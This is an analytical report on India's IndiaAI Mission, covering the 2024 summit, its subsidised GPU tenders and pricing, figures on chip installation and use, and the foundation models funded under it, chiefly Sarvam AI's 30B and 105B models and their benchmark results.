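# The Global IndiaAI Summit 2024 and India's plan for subsidised AI computing

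## The July 2024 summit and the promise of 10,000 GPUs

The IndiaAI Mission is the Indian government's five-year programme for artificial intelligence, and its largest part pays for computing power. At the opening of the Global IndiaAI Summit in New Delhi on 3 July 2024, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, promised that the government would procure "10,000 or more" graphics processing units for this part of the mission through a public–private partnership. The Indian Express (2024) reported that the mission would roll out within two to three months.

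A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that carries out many simple calculations at once. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, but training an AI model consists mostly of the same kind of arithmetic, and GPUs now do most of that work. Indian official counts of "GPUs" also include other AI accelerator chips. Suppliers sell time on GPUs by the GPU-hour, which is one GPU for one hour, so 100 GPUs running for ten hours make 1,000 GPU-hours.

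Training a large model takes more arithmetic than one chip could finish in any useful time. *Compute for India* (Mohanty, 2024) cites a figure of 3,640 petaflop/s-days for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. A machine sustaining one petaflop, or a thousand trillion operations, every second would have needed about ten years. Developers therefore split the job across thousands of chips in parallel. The chips constantly exchange intermediate results over fast links, so their location matters as well as their number. Ten thousand GPUs scattered among a dozen data centres can serve many small users, but they cannot train one model as easily as 10,000 GPUs in a single building.

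### The mission the cabinet approved

Vaishnaw was repeating a figure from four months earlier. The cabinet had approved the mission on 7 March 2024 with a budget of Rs 10,371.92 crore (a crore is ten million), or about $1.25 billion. According to a summary on PMIndia, the prime minister's website, the cabinet called for computing infrastructure of 10,000 or more GPUs "built through public-private partnership". It gave the work to IndiaAI, a unit within the state-run Digital India Corporation, and divided it into seven "pillars". *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), a written reply to Parliament from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), lists the funding for each pillar.

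| Pillar | Purpose | Rs crore | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute Capacity | GPUs and a marketplace for AI services | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation Centre | Indian foundation models | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Startup Financing | Funding for AI startups | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| FutureSkills | University courses and training labs | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Application Development | AI tools for problems that public bodies propose | 689.05 | 6.6% |
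| Datasets Platform | Access to non-personal data | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Safe & Trusted AI | Tools and guidelines for responsible use | 20.46 | 0.2% |
| Overheads and contingency | | 102.69 | 1.0% |

Agrawal (2024) reported in *Big chunk of India AI Mission fund to go into AI compute* that the Lok Sabha, the lower house, had received the same compute figure, Rs 4,563.36 crore, earlier that December. At the summit, Abhishek Singh, an additional secretary at MeitY, had given a rougher figure of "almost 5,000 crore" for GPUs, which headlines reported as half of the mission's funds. The official share for compute is 44 per cent. That comes to about Rs 45.6 lakh, or $55,000, for each of the 10,000 GPUs over five years (a lakh is 100,000).

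### Private chips, public subsidy

The state would not buy the chips itself, although "procure" suggests that it would. Singh said on the summit's second day that the government would not "build up a public-owned, public-run infrastructure", as Mishra reported in *Govt to use 50% of India AI mission funds for GPU procurement*. Private companies would invest in the hardware, and the government would pay part of what users spent on access to it. Users could choose the chip they wanted, whether Nvidia's H100, Intel's Gaudi 2 or an ordinary processor. The ministry would keep some checks, mainly to stop people from obtaining subsidised time and passing it on.

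Under the arrangement, a company buys GPUs and runs them in its own data centre. IndiaAI approves the company as a supplier at agreed prices. Indian procurement rules call this step empanelment, and it does not oblige anyone to buy. A researcher, startup or public body then applies for GPU-hours. If the applicant wants a subsidy, a government committee reviews the project and may cover up to 40 per cent of the approved cost, according to a brief, supported by Amazon Web Services, from the Centre for Society and Policy (2026) at the Indian Institute of Science.

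India also has publicly owned AI machines. MeitY paid for AIRAWAT, an AI supercomputer in Pune run by the state's Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC). Businessworld named Netweb Technologies as the manufacturer. Under this arrangement, a public body picks the hardware once, owns it, and rations time on it among users. If the chips sit idle or age badly, the public bears the loss, whereas under the IndiaAI model the supplier does. Mohanty reported a worry in Indian technology circles that rapid innovation could make the most advanced chips obsolete within a few years. But the IndiaAI model leaves the state with no computer of its own when the subsidy ends, and the state controls the machines only as far as its contracts allow.

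In July 2024 officials had not yet settled how to deliver the subsidy. Mishra noted that S. Krishnan, MeitY's secretary, had mentioned two options: viability gap funding, in which the state pays a company part of the cost of a project that would otherwise lose money, and vouchers, which give the subsidy to users. The eventual scheme is much closer to vouchers. In 2026 Krishnan described it in Outlook Business' *India to Drive Private Investment in AI Infra by Subsidising Compute* as a decision to subsidise access to computing instead of data centres.

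### Two meetings in one

MeitY held the summit at the Bharat Mandapam convention centre on 3 and 4 July. According to the official report, hosted by the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), some 2,000 people attended the summit's twelve side sessions in person and more than 10,000 followed online. MeitY's *IndiaAI Mission* (2024), another reply to Parliament, gives a figure of "12000+ participants", which evidently combines the two groups.

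The summit was also the mid-year meeting of GPAI, which France and Canada announced in 2019 to bring policymakers and AI experts together, and which India chaired in 2024. The side sessions were public, but GPAI's executive and ministerial councils met by invitation only, according to the agenda (IndiaAI, 2024). The summit's diplomatic result, which did not affect the supply of chips, was the members' agreement to merge their work with that of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD (2024) announced the resulting partnership of 44 countries the same day.

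In his speech, Vaishnaw presented the GPUs as part of a broader plan to treat AI as India had treated digital payments. He said that in many places modern technology stays "in the hands of the few" (Northeast Herald, *Global IndiaAI Summit*, 2024). To counter this, the state would invest in a common platform offering data, legal frameworks and computing power to everyone, according to Inc42's *India Will Engage Startups For AI-Centric Digital Public Infrastructure* (2024). Indian officials call such shared systems digital public infrastructure. The best-known examples are Aadhaar, the national identity scheme, and UPI, the payments network.

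The Indian Express reported that the mission would begin to roll out in two to three months, while Telecom Live's *Govt to acquire 10K GPUs in next two-three months* reported that the government would acquire all 10,000 chips in that time. The second timetable was never plausible. In May, an unnamed official had estimated that the GPUs would take 18 to 24 months to install, according to Informist's *Govt may allocate 10 bln rupees for IndiaAI mission FY25, says source*. Later in July, the national budget gave the whole mission Rs 551.75 crore for its first year, about 5 per cent of the total outlay (Businessworld, 2024). Procurement did begin on schedule on 16 August, six weeks after the speech, when IndiaAI invited companies to apply as suppliers.

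### What the panels made of it

The first session, on the morning of 3 July, covered large language models, the foundation models that produce text. Its speakers came from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, IIT Bombay and Sarvam AI, a startup that would later train models on subsidised GPUs. Several thought that no single model could serve India. Mohit Sewak of Nvidia pointed to the country's 22 constitutionally recognised languages and some 10,500 dialects. Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research said that existing models reflected an outsider's view of Indian culture and sometimes produced stereotyped images of it. Ganesh Ramakrishnan of IIT Bombay wanted more work on algorithms, since better methods can partly make up for scarce data.

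In the afternoon, Mohanty, then a fellow at the think tank Carnegie India, moderated a panel called "India's Infrastructure Readiness for AI". Of the eleven other speakers, eight worked for companies that sell chips, servers or cloud services: AMD, Nvidia, Intel, HPE, Netweb, Microsoft, Reliance Jio and Yotta. These companies had an interest in India buying more GPUs, so the panel's claims about how many the country needed deserve some skepticism. Its claims about cost are more useful because the speakers knew how much the machines cost to run.

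Sambit Sahu, a senior vice president at Krutrim, the Ola group's AI company, argued that 10,000 GPUs would not be enough. The official report garbles his example, but *India's Future AI Game Plan* (Paromita Gupta, 2024) states clearly that training a model like GPT-4, with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), takes around 25,000 GPUs for three months. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or hardware, so this was an outsider's estimate. It implies about 54 million GPU-hours, which would take all 10,000 of India's promised GPUs seven and a half months, if they were in one cluster with no other users. *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (ANI, 2026) reports that the mission had sanctioned 93.18 lakh GPU-hours, or 9.3 million, for 237 projects by August 2026. All those projects together had therefore been allotted about a sixth of the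 computing time in Sahu's example.

Whether this counts against the target depends on what the GPUs were for. Mohanty had written in May that the figure looked conservative, since Meta alone expected to have computing power equal to 600,000 H100s. But he had also found that local demand was unclear. Anecdotal evidence suggested that most Indian startups used computing to run AI models, which takes far less of it than training them. Ten thousand GPUs could meet much of the demand from hundreds of such users. Sahu's objection holds only if India means to train models on the scale of the largest American ones, and the cabinet had left that open by asking for both "Large Multimodal Models" and models for particular sectors. Sahu proposed that India use its large pool of chip engineers to design cheaper GPUs and so avoid paying Western suppliers' margins, but that could not have helped with a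 purchase due to start within months.

Sunil Gupta, chief executive of the data-centre company Yotta, described a deadlock in which few firms built AI products because GPUs in India were scarce and expensive, and nobody had much reason to buy GPUs because there were so few such firms. He said computing at $2.50 an hour was affordable for most startups that had raised money, but students, researchers and very young companies might need help. He wanted that help to go directly to users, not suppliers.

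Yotta stood to gain from this, since subsidised users would spend their money with companies like his, and it later became a supplier to the mission. But the argument has merit, because the state pays a user subsidy only when somebody runs a job, whereas it pays a grant for building a data centre even if nobody uses the chips. A user subsidy doesn't guarantee suppliers any customers, however, so it breaks the deadlock only if companies believe that demand will come. Some evidently did, as the government told the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house, in February 2025 that qualified bidders had offered 18,693 GPUs and had already installed 14,461 of them.

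At Gupta's price of $2.50 an hour, renting 10,000 GPUs around the clock for five years would cost about $1.1 billion. The compute pillar's budget of about $550 million would cover half of that. This was reasonable for a plan that shared costs with users, but not enough to make computing free for everyone.

Gaurav Aggarwal, who led AI at the telecoms company Reliance Jio, said that about 60 per cent of the cost of deploying GPUs goes on hardware and related infrastructure. The other 40 per cent goes on data centres, power, internet, cybersecurity and other running costs, which are lower in India. On these figures, running costs a quarter below those elsewhere would reduce the total by only a tenth. This limits how far lower running costs could help India undercut the world, as Gupta hoped they would. India does not control the price of the equipment, so Aggarwal called for domestic production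 and a complete change in the supply chain for AI chips. He treated 10,000 GPUs as a minimum.

The speakers agreed that India should have "sovereign" AI infrastructure but meant quite different things by it. Vishal Dhupar of Nvidia said it required skills, manpower and access to computing. He thought India already had all three and that it was known how to source the chips. Ranganath Sadasiv of the server maker HPE defined sovereignty as control over data that matters to an organisation or a country. Rohini Srivathsa of Microsoft spoke of both an "axis of control" and an "axis of innovation", and stressed speed. Hirdey Vikram of Netweb, which builds servers in India, wanted locally produced hardware. Each definition suited the speaker's company. India could meet Nvidia's definition with imported GPUs, while Netweb's required hardware made in India.

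Mohanty had asked the government in May to explain what it meant by a "sovereign compute facility", but the session did not produce an answer. At the session on safety and governance later that afternoon, Sharad Sharma, a co-founder of the technology think tank iSPIRT, said that digital public infrastructure, the model Vaishnaw had invoked that morning, could not by itself give India strategic autonomy in AI. He wanted the country to protect parts of its domestic market and fund industrial research at the stage before products exist.

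## How the tenders set the price of GPU time

IndiaAI opened the bidding on 16 August 2024 with a request for empanelment. A supplier reportedly had to offer at least 1,000 AI chips through its cloud service within six months of signing. The original deadline was 6 September, according to Inc42. More than 50 service providers attended a meeting about the terms, and after answering their questions, IndiaAI amended the tender and extended the deadline to 28 November.

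### Ten suppliers and one price

Nineteen companies bid. According to MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025), officials dropped six after an initial check, heard presentations from the other 13 and found ten technically qualified. They then opened those ten companies' price bids on 22 January 2025. The ten included Jio Platforms and Tata Communications, which belong to two of India's largest business groups, as well as Yotta and smaller cloud companies such as E2E Networks and NxtGen. The companies are empanelled for 36 months, and the two sides can agree to extend this by another 12.

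Each company quoted a separate price for every type of chip it offered and every length of commitment, from an hour to a year. The lowest bid in each category, called the L1 price, sets the price for every supplier in it. IndiaAI empanels the lowest bidder first, and other companies can join the category only by matching that bid. A company that cannot afford to match it has to withdraw those chips. This probably explains why the ten companies offered 18,693 GPUs but, as MeitY's *Democratization of AI Infrastructure* (2025) records, had agreed to supply only 14,517 at L1 rates by March 2025.

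IndiaAI then reopened the bidding every quarter and asked for prices at or below the existing L1 rates. Seven companies qualified in the second round. Four were new suppliers, and three of these (Cyfuture, Ishan Infotech and Sify) had bid unsuccessfully in the first round. The table gives on-demand prices in rupees per chip per hour, from MeitY's January list and the Press Information Bureau's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025).

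| Chip | Listed market price | L1, January 2025 | L1, May 2025 | May price less 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 SXM | not listed | no bid | 323.00 | 193.80 |
| Nvidia H200 SXM | 645.00 | 140.00 | 140.00 | 84.00 |
| Nvidia H100 SXM | 480.00 | 170.00 | 153.00 | 91.80 |
| Nvidia A100 80GB | 226.00 | 151.00 | 135.90 | 81.54 |
| AMD MI300X | 378.00 | 210.28 | 168.22 | 100.93 |
| Nvidia L40S | 355.55 | 75.00 | 67.50 | 40.50 |
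| Intel Gaudi 2 | 110.00 | 64.00 | 57.60 | 34.56 |

In January, E2E Networks made the lowest bid for the H100 SXM, the version of Nvidia's chip built for large training servers, at Rs 170 (about $2) an hour on demand. The full 40 per cent subsidy took off Rs 68, leaving the user to pay the supplier Rs 102. Reserving the chip for a year lowered the price to Rs 130 an hour before the subsidy and Rs 78 after it. In May, Cyfuture brought the on-demand price down to Rs 153, or about Rs 92 with the full subsidy.

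Cyfuture's bids for the H100 SXM, A100, L40S and Gaudi 2 were each exactly 10 per cent below the January price, so the company apparently based them on the published list rather than on its own costs. Its bid became the benchmark for the H100 SXM, although IndiaAI lists it as offering only 168 of the mission's 16,496 H100s. Better chips do not always cost more. The H200 is newer than the H100 and has more memory, but it costs less because NxtGen bid low for it.

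### Discounts from what?

MeitY's discounts depend heavily on the market price it chose for comparison. E2E also made the lowest bid for a server with eight H100 SXM chips, at Rs 1,360 an hour, eight times its price for one chip. MeitY put the discount at 65 per cent for the single chip and 88 per cent for the server, because it had listed the server's market price as Rs 11,208, or Rs 1,401 per chip, against Rs 480 for a chip on its own. At Rs 480 per chip, the server's discount would also have been 65 per cent.

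Even that may overstate the discount. The $2.50 an hour that Gupta gave at the summit was worth about Rs 215 in January 2025. If he meant an H100, E2E's bid was only about a fifth below what he, an Indian supplier, already thought he could charge.

Where few companies competed, an L1 price could be very high. Locuz Enterprise Solutions bid Rs 9,966 an hour and won the category for eight PCIe H100s, the type that fits into ordinary servers. That was more than seven times E2E's price for eight SXM chips. In May, Vensysco offered eight PCIe chips for Rs 2,008 an hour.

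MeitY's *Current Status of AI Hardware Infrastructure* (2025) gives an average discount of 42 per cent across all chips. The benchmarks vary so much that this figure deserves little weight. The average price of Rs 115.85 an hour is more useful, although it covers both cheap chips for running small models and expensive chips for training large models.

In February 2026 the Press Information Bureau advertised "high-end GPUs" at a lower price, Rs 65 an hour. veda.ng, a blog that compiles press and parliamentary figures on the mission, takes this to be the price of entry-level chips. It is more likely an average after the subsidy, since Rs 115 less 40 per cent is Rs 69. Either way, nobody training a large model would pay so little. At the May 2025 prices, a user receiving the full subsidy would pay Rs 92 an hour for an H100 and Rs 194 for a B200.

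### Counting the chips

Official statements have described chips at quite different stages as India's "capacity".

| Date | GPUs | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 18,693 | Offered by the ten qualified bidders |
| March 2025 | 14,517 | Offered at L1 rates |
| May 2025 | 34,333 | Empanelled after the second round |
| June 2025 | about 17,300 | Reported installed |
| March 2026 | 38,231 | "Onboarded" after the third round |

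The March 2025 figure is easy to confuse with the 14,461 GPUs that MeitY described in February as already installed. Those were part of the original 18,693, and some may have dropped out when their owners would not match the L1 price. Agrawal (2025), in *10 Firms Set To Provide 14K GPUs*, reported that just over 10,000 of the accepted GPUs were already available and that companies still had to buy the other 4,000.

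The second round added 15,916 GPUs. Adding these to the March figure gives 30,433, but the Press Information Bureau reported a total of 34,333. It started from 18,417 "empanelled" GPUs, 3,900 more than MeitY had reported two months earlier. Suppliers may have agreed to match more prices in the meantime, but the bureau did not explain the difference. Telecomlive's *Third tender set to add 3,800 GPUs to IndiaAI GPU cluster* reported that the third round brought in about 3,850 chips, including 1,050 of Google's Trillium processors, but no new companies.

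Installation was much slower. About half of the 34,333 GPUs were in place when IndiaAI reviewed progress with its suppliers on 16 June 2025, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission*. Indian Infrastructure's *More than 17,000 GPUs installed under IndiaAI Mission* reports that Yotta had installed nearly half of its allocation and NxtGen 51 per cent. Jio and CtrlS had installed none, less than two months before the 7 August deadline. Cyfuture, which had undercut everyone in the second round, had installed 4 per cent.

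Later totals do not show how much of the gap the suppliers have closed, because a chip can be "onboarded" before it is running. The number of chips listed is also uncertain. IndiaAI's table of suppliers adds up to 45,081 chips, while the total usually given is 38,000. Much of the difference comes from Ishan Infotech, which the table credits with 4,548 Trillium processors, although the mission's chief executive had announced only 50 from that company.

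Yotta accounts for 17,408 of the chips in the table, or 39 per cent. Half of the 14 suppliers offer between 1,000 and 1,080 each, barely above the reported minimum for taking part. The total therefore reflects that minimum and Yotta's ambitions at least as much as any estimate of what Indian users need.

The government has kept announcing plans for more GPUs. In February 2026, the Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* reported that MeitY planned to add 25,000, mostly B200s. After that month's AI summit in New Delhi, Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity* gave the figure as 20,000. By October, officials were describing a round for 10,000.

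The state has also ordered its own machine, two years after Abhishek Singh ruled out publicly owned infrastructure. *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* reports that in August 2026 the government told the Lok Sabha it had issued a purchase order for a system of about 1.1 exaflops (1.1 billion billion operations a second) at a government data centre in Shastri Park, Delhi. AIRAWAT's 320 A100 chips are rated at 200 petaflops, so by the same measure the new system would equal about 1,760 A100s. That would be large for an Indian public institution but small compared with the private capacity on the mission's list.

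### How much of it people use

The same reply to the Lok Sabha listed 15 suppliers and the 237 approved projects. The projects had received 93.18 lakh (about 9.3 million) GPU-hours, an average of about 39,000 each, which is enough to run 54 GPUs for a month. If 38,231 GPUs ran all year, they would supply about 335 million GPU-hours, so the projects together had received less than 3 per cent of one year's capacity.

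The total of 93.18 lakh GPU-hours for 237 projects almost certainly leaves out the mission's largest grants, which went to companies building foundation models. Sarvam AI's reported allocation of 4,096 H100s for six months comes to about 179 lakh GPU-hours, nearly twice that total. The subsidy also seems too large for the hours reported. IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users* puts the subsidy allocated through its portal at Rs 1,325.87 crore. Divided among 93.18 lakh hours, that would be more than Rs 1,400 an hour, several times the full price of even a B200.

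The real total can be roughly estimated from the subsidy. At E2E's six-month rate of Rs 139 an hour for an H100, the subsidy of Rs 1,325.87 crore would pay for about 95 million GPU-hours if it covered users' whole bills, or 240 million if it covered 40 per cent of them. On these assumptions, the mission has granted between a quarter and three quarters of a year's capacity. Most of that must have gone to a handful of model developers. The state pays for the allocations only as work proceeds. According to veda.ng, IndiaAI had received just Rs 400.94 crore for all its activities by 9 February 2026.

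Counts of chips in use also point to a large surplus, though they differ on its size. The Takshashila Institution, a policy think tank, found just over 300 users and 15,114 GPUs in use in February 2026. A month later, Telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) reported that only a fifth of the chips on the portal were in use. This fits figures that veda.ng repeats from an Economic Times report on an IndiaAI letter to suppliers. Companies had committed 33,099 GPUs, IndiaAI had assigned 12,638 to users, and users were running 7,418. The Takshashila figure is closer to the number assigned, so it may include chips that users had received but not yet started using.

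Telecomlive blamed slow deployment, slow allocation and users' lack of money. The delay is visible in the rules for applicants that IndiaAI publishes on the portal. An applicant first proves eligibility and then submits a project proposal with an estimated bill. IndiaAI automatically approves requests for less than 5,000 GPU-hours, or about 26 days on a server with eight chips. A committee reviews larger requests. It accepts them from the 1st to the 25th of each month and publishes its decisions around the 10th of the next, so a startup that applies on the 1st waits almost six weeks. If approved, the startup has 30 days to begin before the approval expires.

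The think tank Takshashila argued that the subsidy had replaced a financial barrier with an administrative one. Startups need official recognition and AI experience, and researchers need an h-index of at least 5 (five papers with at least five citations each) or an equivalent record. Takshashila proposed vouchers that people could spend on any cloud meeting common technical standards, in return for publishing their models and data. Vouchers would speed up access, but some vetting is hard to avoid when the state sells computing below its market price, since officials have worried from the beginning that people would resell it.

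Users had other complaints. In *India's AI compute race* (Singh 2026), Abhijeet Kate of the consultancy digiCloud Solutions called a seven-day limit on leases a real risk for companies adapting existing models. The limit cannot apply to every allocation, since the tenders include prices for reservations of up to a year. Omprakash Subbarao, who heads a research and development body at the Indian Institute of Science, said that many of the GPUs suited running models better than training the most advanced ones. The supplier table gives this only limited support, because 72 per cent of the chips in it are H100s, H200s and B200s, which are suited to training. But the table lists the chips that companies have offered, and the mix they have installed may differ. It also does not show how many of the chips share a fast network.

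### The state takes on the risk of idle chips

In October 2026 a senior official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now" (*Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms*, 2026). The government was likely to encourage suppliers to sell computing time to customers worldwide at commercial rates. The suppliers had asked for this to stay profitable until Indian demand grew.

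The L1 price is the price before the subsidy, so the supplier alone bears the cost of a low bid, although one official said that companies could not offer foreigners the L1 price because the government subsidised it. A company that bid close to its costs, or below them, to get onto the list would therefore need better-paying customers elsewhere. E2E Networks found one in November, when it won a 36-month international order worth Rs 136 crore from a developer of foundation models (Yadav, 2026, *E2E Networks Bags ₹136 Crore International Order*). At the rates in the January 2025 list, that would pay for roughly 150 to 400 H100s over the period. Such orders use idle chips, but a GPU reserved for a foreign customer for three years is not available to Indian applicants, even if it still appears in the mission's total.

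MeitY also changed the terms for its next 10,000 GPUs. Under the earlier rounds, the government paid suppliers nothing for idle chips. Under the new terms, it will buy five years of GPU time from the winning companies and hand it out as people apply, so it will pay even for the hours that nobody uses.

The new terms could cost the state far more than the old ones if many GPU hours go unused. At the average L1 price of Rs 115, running 10,000 GPUs around the clock for five years would cost about Rs 5,000 crore, more than the Rs 4,563 crore that the cabinet set aside for the entire compute pillar. If users took every hour and paid 60 per cent of the price, the state would pay about Rs 2,000 crore under either set of terms. If they took only a fifth of the hours, it would pay about Rs 400 crore under the old terms and Rs 4,400 crore under the new ones. These figures are illustrative, since officials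 have not published a total and a five-year commitment should earn a lower price. E2E's rate for a one-year reservation was 24 per cent below its hourly rate.

The case for the change is reasonable. Bidders in the fourth round had complained that rising costs and short contracts made large investments hard to sustain. A guaranteed buyer makes it easier to raise money for chips, which one official gave as a reason for the new terms. But the guarantee also means that the state bears the risk that the hardware will age, which the companies bore under the original design. Five years of GPU time bought in late 2026 would run until about 2031, two years after the mission is due to end.

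In mid-October officials still described the 10,000 GPUs as a future purchase and named no winners. Nine companies had qualified for the technical stage of the fourth round, which appears to be the round with the new terms. Yotta alone had proposed 17,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips.

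## The Indian foundation models trained with subsidised computing

The mission's largest grants of GPU time went to companies building foundation models. The government chose them through a separate call for proposals, which Vaishnaw opened on 30 January 2025, the day he announced the first GPU prices. As *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI* points out, this was ten days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download).

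### Whom the government chose

Startups, researchers and entrepreneurs could apply to build a large language model, a small one, or a multimodal model, which handles images or sound as well as text. MeitY required them to train on Indian datasets so that the models would suit Indian languages and conditions. But its announcement set no minimum share of Indian data and did not require developers to train a model from scratch.

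Assessors looked at the team's record, the data and model design, the timetable, the intended uses, compliance with data-protection law, and whether the project could support itself commercially. MeitY offered grants and computing credits, which it would release as developers reached agreed milestones. It could also invest in a company in return for shares. Applicants could raise money elsewhere too. Officials considered proposals in the order they arrived.

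The government had received 506 proposals by 30 April 2025, according to the Press Information Bureau. Of these, 43 were for large language models, Abhishek Singh said in a speech covered by Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission’s Foundational LLMs*. The government chose Sarvam AI on 26 April, announced Soket AI, Gnani AI and Gan AI on 30 May, and added eight more in September. By August 2026 the total was 20, made up of 12 large multimodal models and eight small language models, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*. The applicants keep the intellectual property, so the public can use a model freely only if its developer agrees to release it.

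### Sarvam AI's grant

Sarvam committed to building an open-source model with 120 billion parameters for government and public services. *India's First Sovereign LLM Initiative*, published by the Institute of Chartered Accountants of India, says Sarvam would build the model "entirely from scratch" on computers in India.

Sarvam received 4,096 Nvidia H100s from Yotta for six months. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reports a subsidy of Rs 98.68 crore on a project cost of Rs 246.71 crore, which is the usual 40 per cent. But it also reports that the state would pay the entire computing bill of companies building foundation models. The second statement is probably right, because Press Information Bureau's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026) puts Sarvam's "financial and compute support" at Rs 246.72 crore (about $29 million),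 almost exactly the full project cost.

The government may receive a stake in Sarvam in return for the other 60 per cent. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reported that it would do so through convertible instruments linked to the computing support, which later turn into shares. Sarvam was then raising money at a valuation of $1.5 billion. The remaining Rs 148 crore would buy a little over 1 per cent of the company at that valuation.

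At E2E's six-month L1 price of Rs 139 an hour, Rs 246.71 crore would buy 17.7 million GPU-hours. That is almost exactly what 4,096 chips would supply running nonstop for six months, so officials almost certainly priced the grant at the L1 rate. Sarvam also seems to have used the chips as a single cluster. Nvidia reports that its training software scaled almost linearly across more than 4,096 H100s, so doubling the chips nearly doubled the speed. Such scaling requires the chips to share a fast network, though Nvidia sold the hardware and has an interest in praising it.

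### The models Sarvam released

Sarvam showed two models, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The larger model was an eighth smaller than promised. In March, Sarvam released the weights of both under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to modify and sell them (Open Source For You, *Sarvam Releases 30B And 105B LLMs Under Apache 2.0*, 2026).

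Both are mixture-of-experts models. Parts of each model are split into many small networks, or "experts" (128 in Sarvam's case), and a router sends each piece of text to only a few of them. The 105B model therefore uses about 10 billion of its parameters at a time and the 30B model about 2.4 billion, so running them takes much less computing than using all their parameters would. The larger model also compresses the record it keeps of earlier text, so long documents take up less memory.

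According to Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*, the company trained both models from scratch in India on the mission's GPUs. It used 16 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for the smaller model and 12 trillion for the larger one. The training data included web pages, code, mathematics and a good deal of synthetic data (text written by other models). A "substantial portion" of the training budget went to the ten most widely spoken Indian languages. The company gives no percentage, so outsiders cannot judge how far the models meet MeitY's requirement for Indian data.

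After this stage, Sarvam trained the models on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and receives a reward for good answers. Some rewards came from automatic checks, such as running the model's code, and others from grading answers against a list of criteria.

A rough estimate from the published figures is that the main training runs needed less than 5 per cent of the 17.7 million GPU-hours in the grant. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, or roughly 950 billion trillion operations for the two models together. An H100 working at a third of its rated speed would take about 800,000 hours to do that. Even if Sarvam's training was much less efficient, most of the GPU-hours must have gone to trial runs, synthetic data, reinforcement learning and speech models, or been lost to idle chips. A shortage of GPU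 time is therefore unlikely to explain why Sarvam stopped at 105 billion parameters.

### How well they perform

Sarvam compared the 105B model with open-weight models of similar size, including GLM-4.5-Air from the Chinese company Zhipu and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The 105B model beat GLM-4.5-Air on 13 of 14 tests. However, GLM-4.5-Air scored higher in a separate evaluation by the testing company Artificial Analysis, *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (April 2026).

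| Test | Tested by | Sarvam 105B | GLM-4.5-Air | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | Sarvam | 78.7 | 75.0 | 80.1 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics, no tools) | Sarvam | 88.3 | 83.3 | 90.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming problems) | Sarvam | 71.7 | 59.5 | 72.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | Sarvam | 45.0 | 57.6 | 50.6 |
| Tau2 (multi-step customer service tasks) | Sarvam | 68.3 | 53.2 | 65.8 |
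| Intelligence Index (combined score) | Artificial Analysis | 18 | 23 | 33 |

The two sets of results are compatible because they cover different tasks. Sarvam's list contains many mathematics tests, on which its model does well. Artificial Analysis also tested difficult command-line tasks, of which the 105B model completed 1.5 per cent and GLM-4.5-Air 20.5 per cent. Both Sarvam models scored badly on a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers, because they tended to give a wrong answer rather than none. But the 105B model beat GLM-4.5-Air on the combined score for agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps, and it uses fewer parameters at a time.

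The 30B model scored 12 on the same index, compared with 22 for Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen3 30B. Sarvam reports two different AIME scores for its 30B model, 80.0 in a table and 88.3 in the text. The second is the larger model's score, so Sarvam probably copied it by mistake.

All these tests are mainly or entirely in English, while the best reason to build an Indian model is to serve people who use other languages. Sarvam made its own test for this by translating 110 English prompts into 22 Indian languages, in both native scripts and the Latin letters people often use in messages. It then used Google's Gemini 3 to choose the better of two models' answers. Gemini chose the 105B model's answers over its competitors' in 90 per cent of comparisons on average, and the 30B model's in 89 per cent.

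Those are large margins, but Sarvam designed the test itself, and translated English questions may not resemble what Indians ask. Sarvam has published the prompts, so others could repeat the test. No outside group appears to have published a comparable test of either model in Indian languages.

Outside results for Saaras v3, Sarvam's speech recognition system, come from the developers of a competing system. In *SraVaani 1.0* (2026), Saaras and Google's Gemini 3 Flash both got 14.5 per cent of Hindi words wrong. Saaras was clearly better in Assamese (19.1 per cent against 23.2) and Konkani (57.3 against 80.9), and slightly worse in Bengali and Gujarati. A third system, Indic Conformer, beat Saaras in all five languages. If Sarvam's text models follow the same pattern, its advantage over foreign companies will be greatest in the languages with the fewest speakers online, but speech results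 are weak evidence about text models.

### What the other developers delivered

Sarvam came closer to its promise than any other developer whose target and result are both known.

| Developer | Promise | Launched by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam AI | Open-source model, 120 billion parameters | 105 billion and 30 billion |
| Soket AI | Open-source model, 120 billion | EKA-1, size not announced |
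| Gnani AI | Voice model, 14 billion | Speech models, sizes not announced |
| Gan AI | Multilingual speech model, 70 billion | Nothing under this name; possibly Chariot-1, size not announced |
| BharatGen | Multimodal model, up to 1 trillion | Param2, 17 billion |

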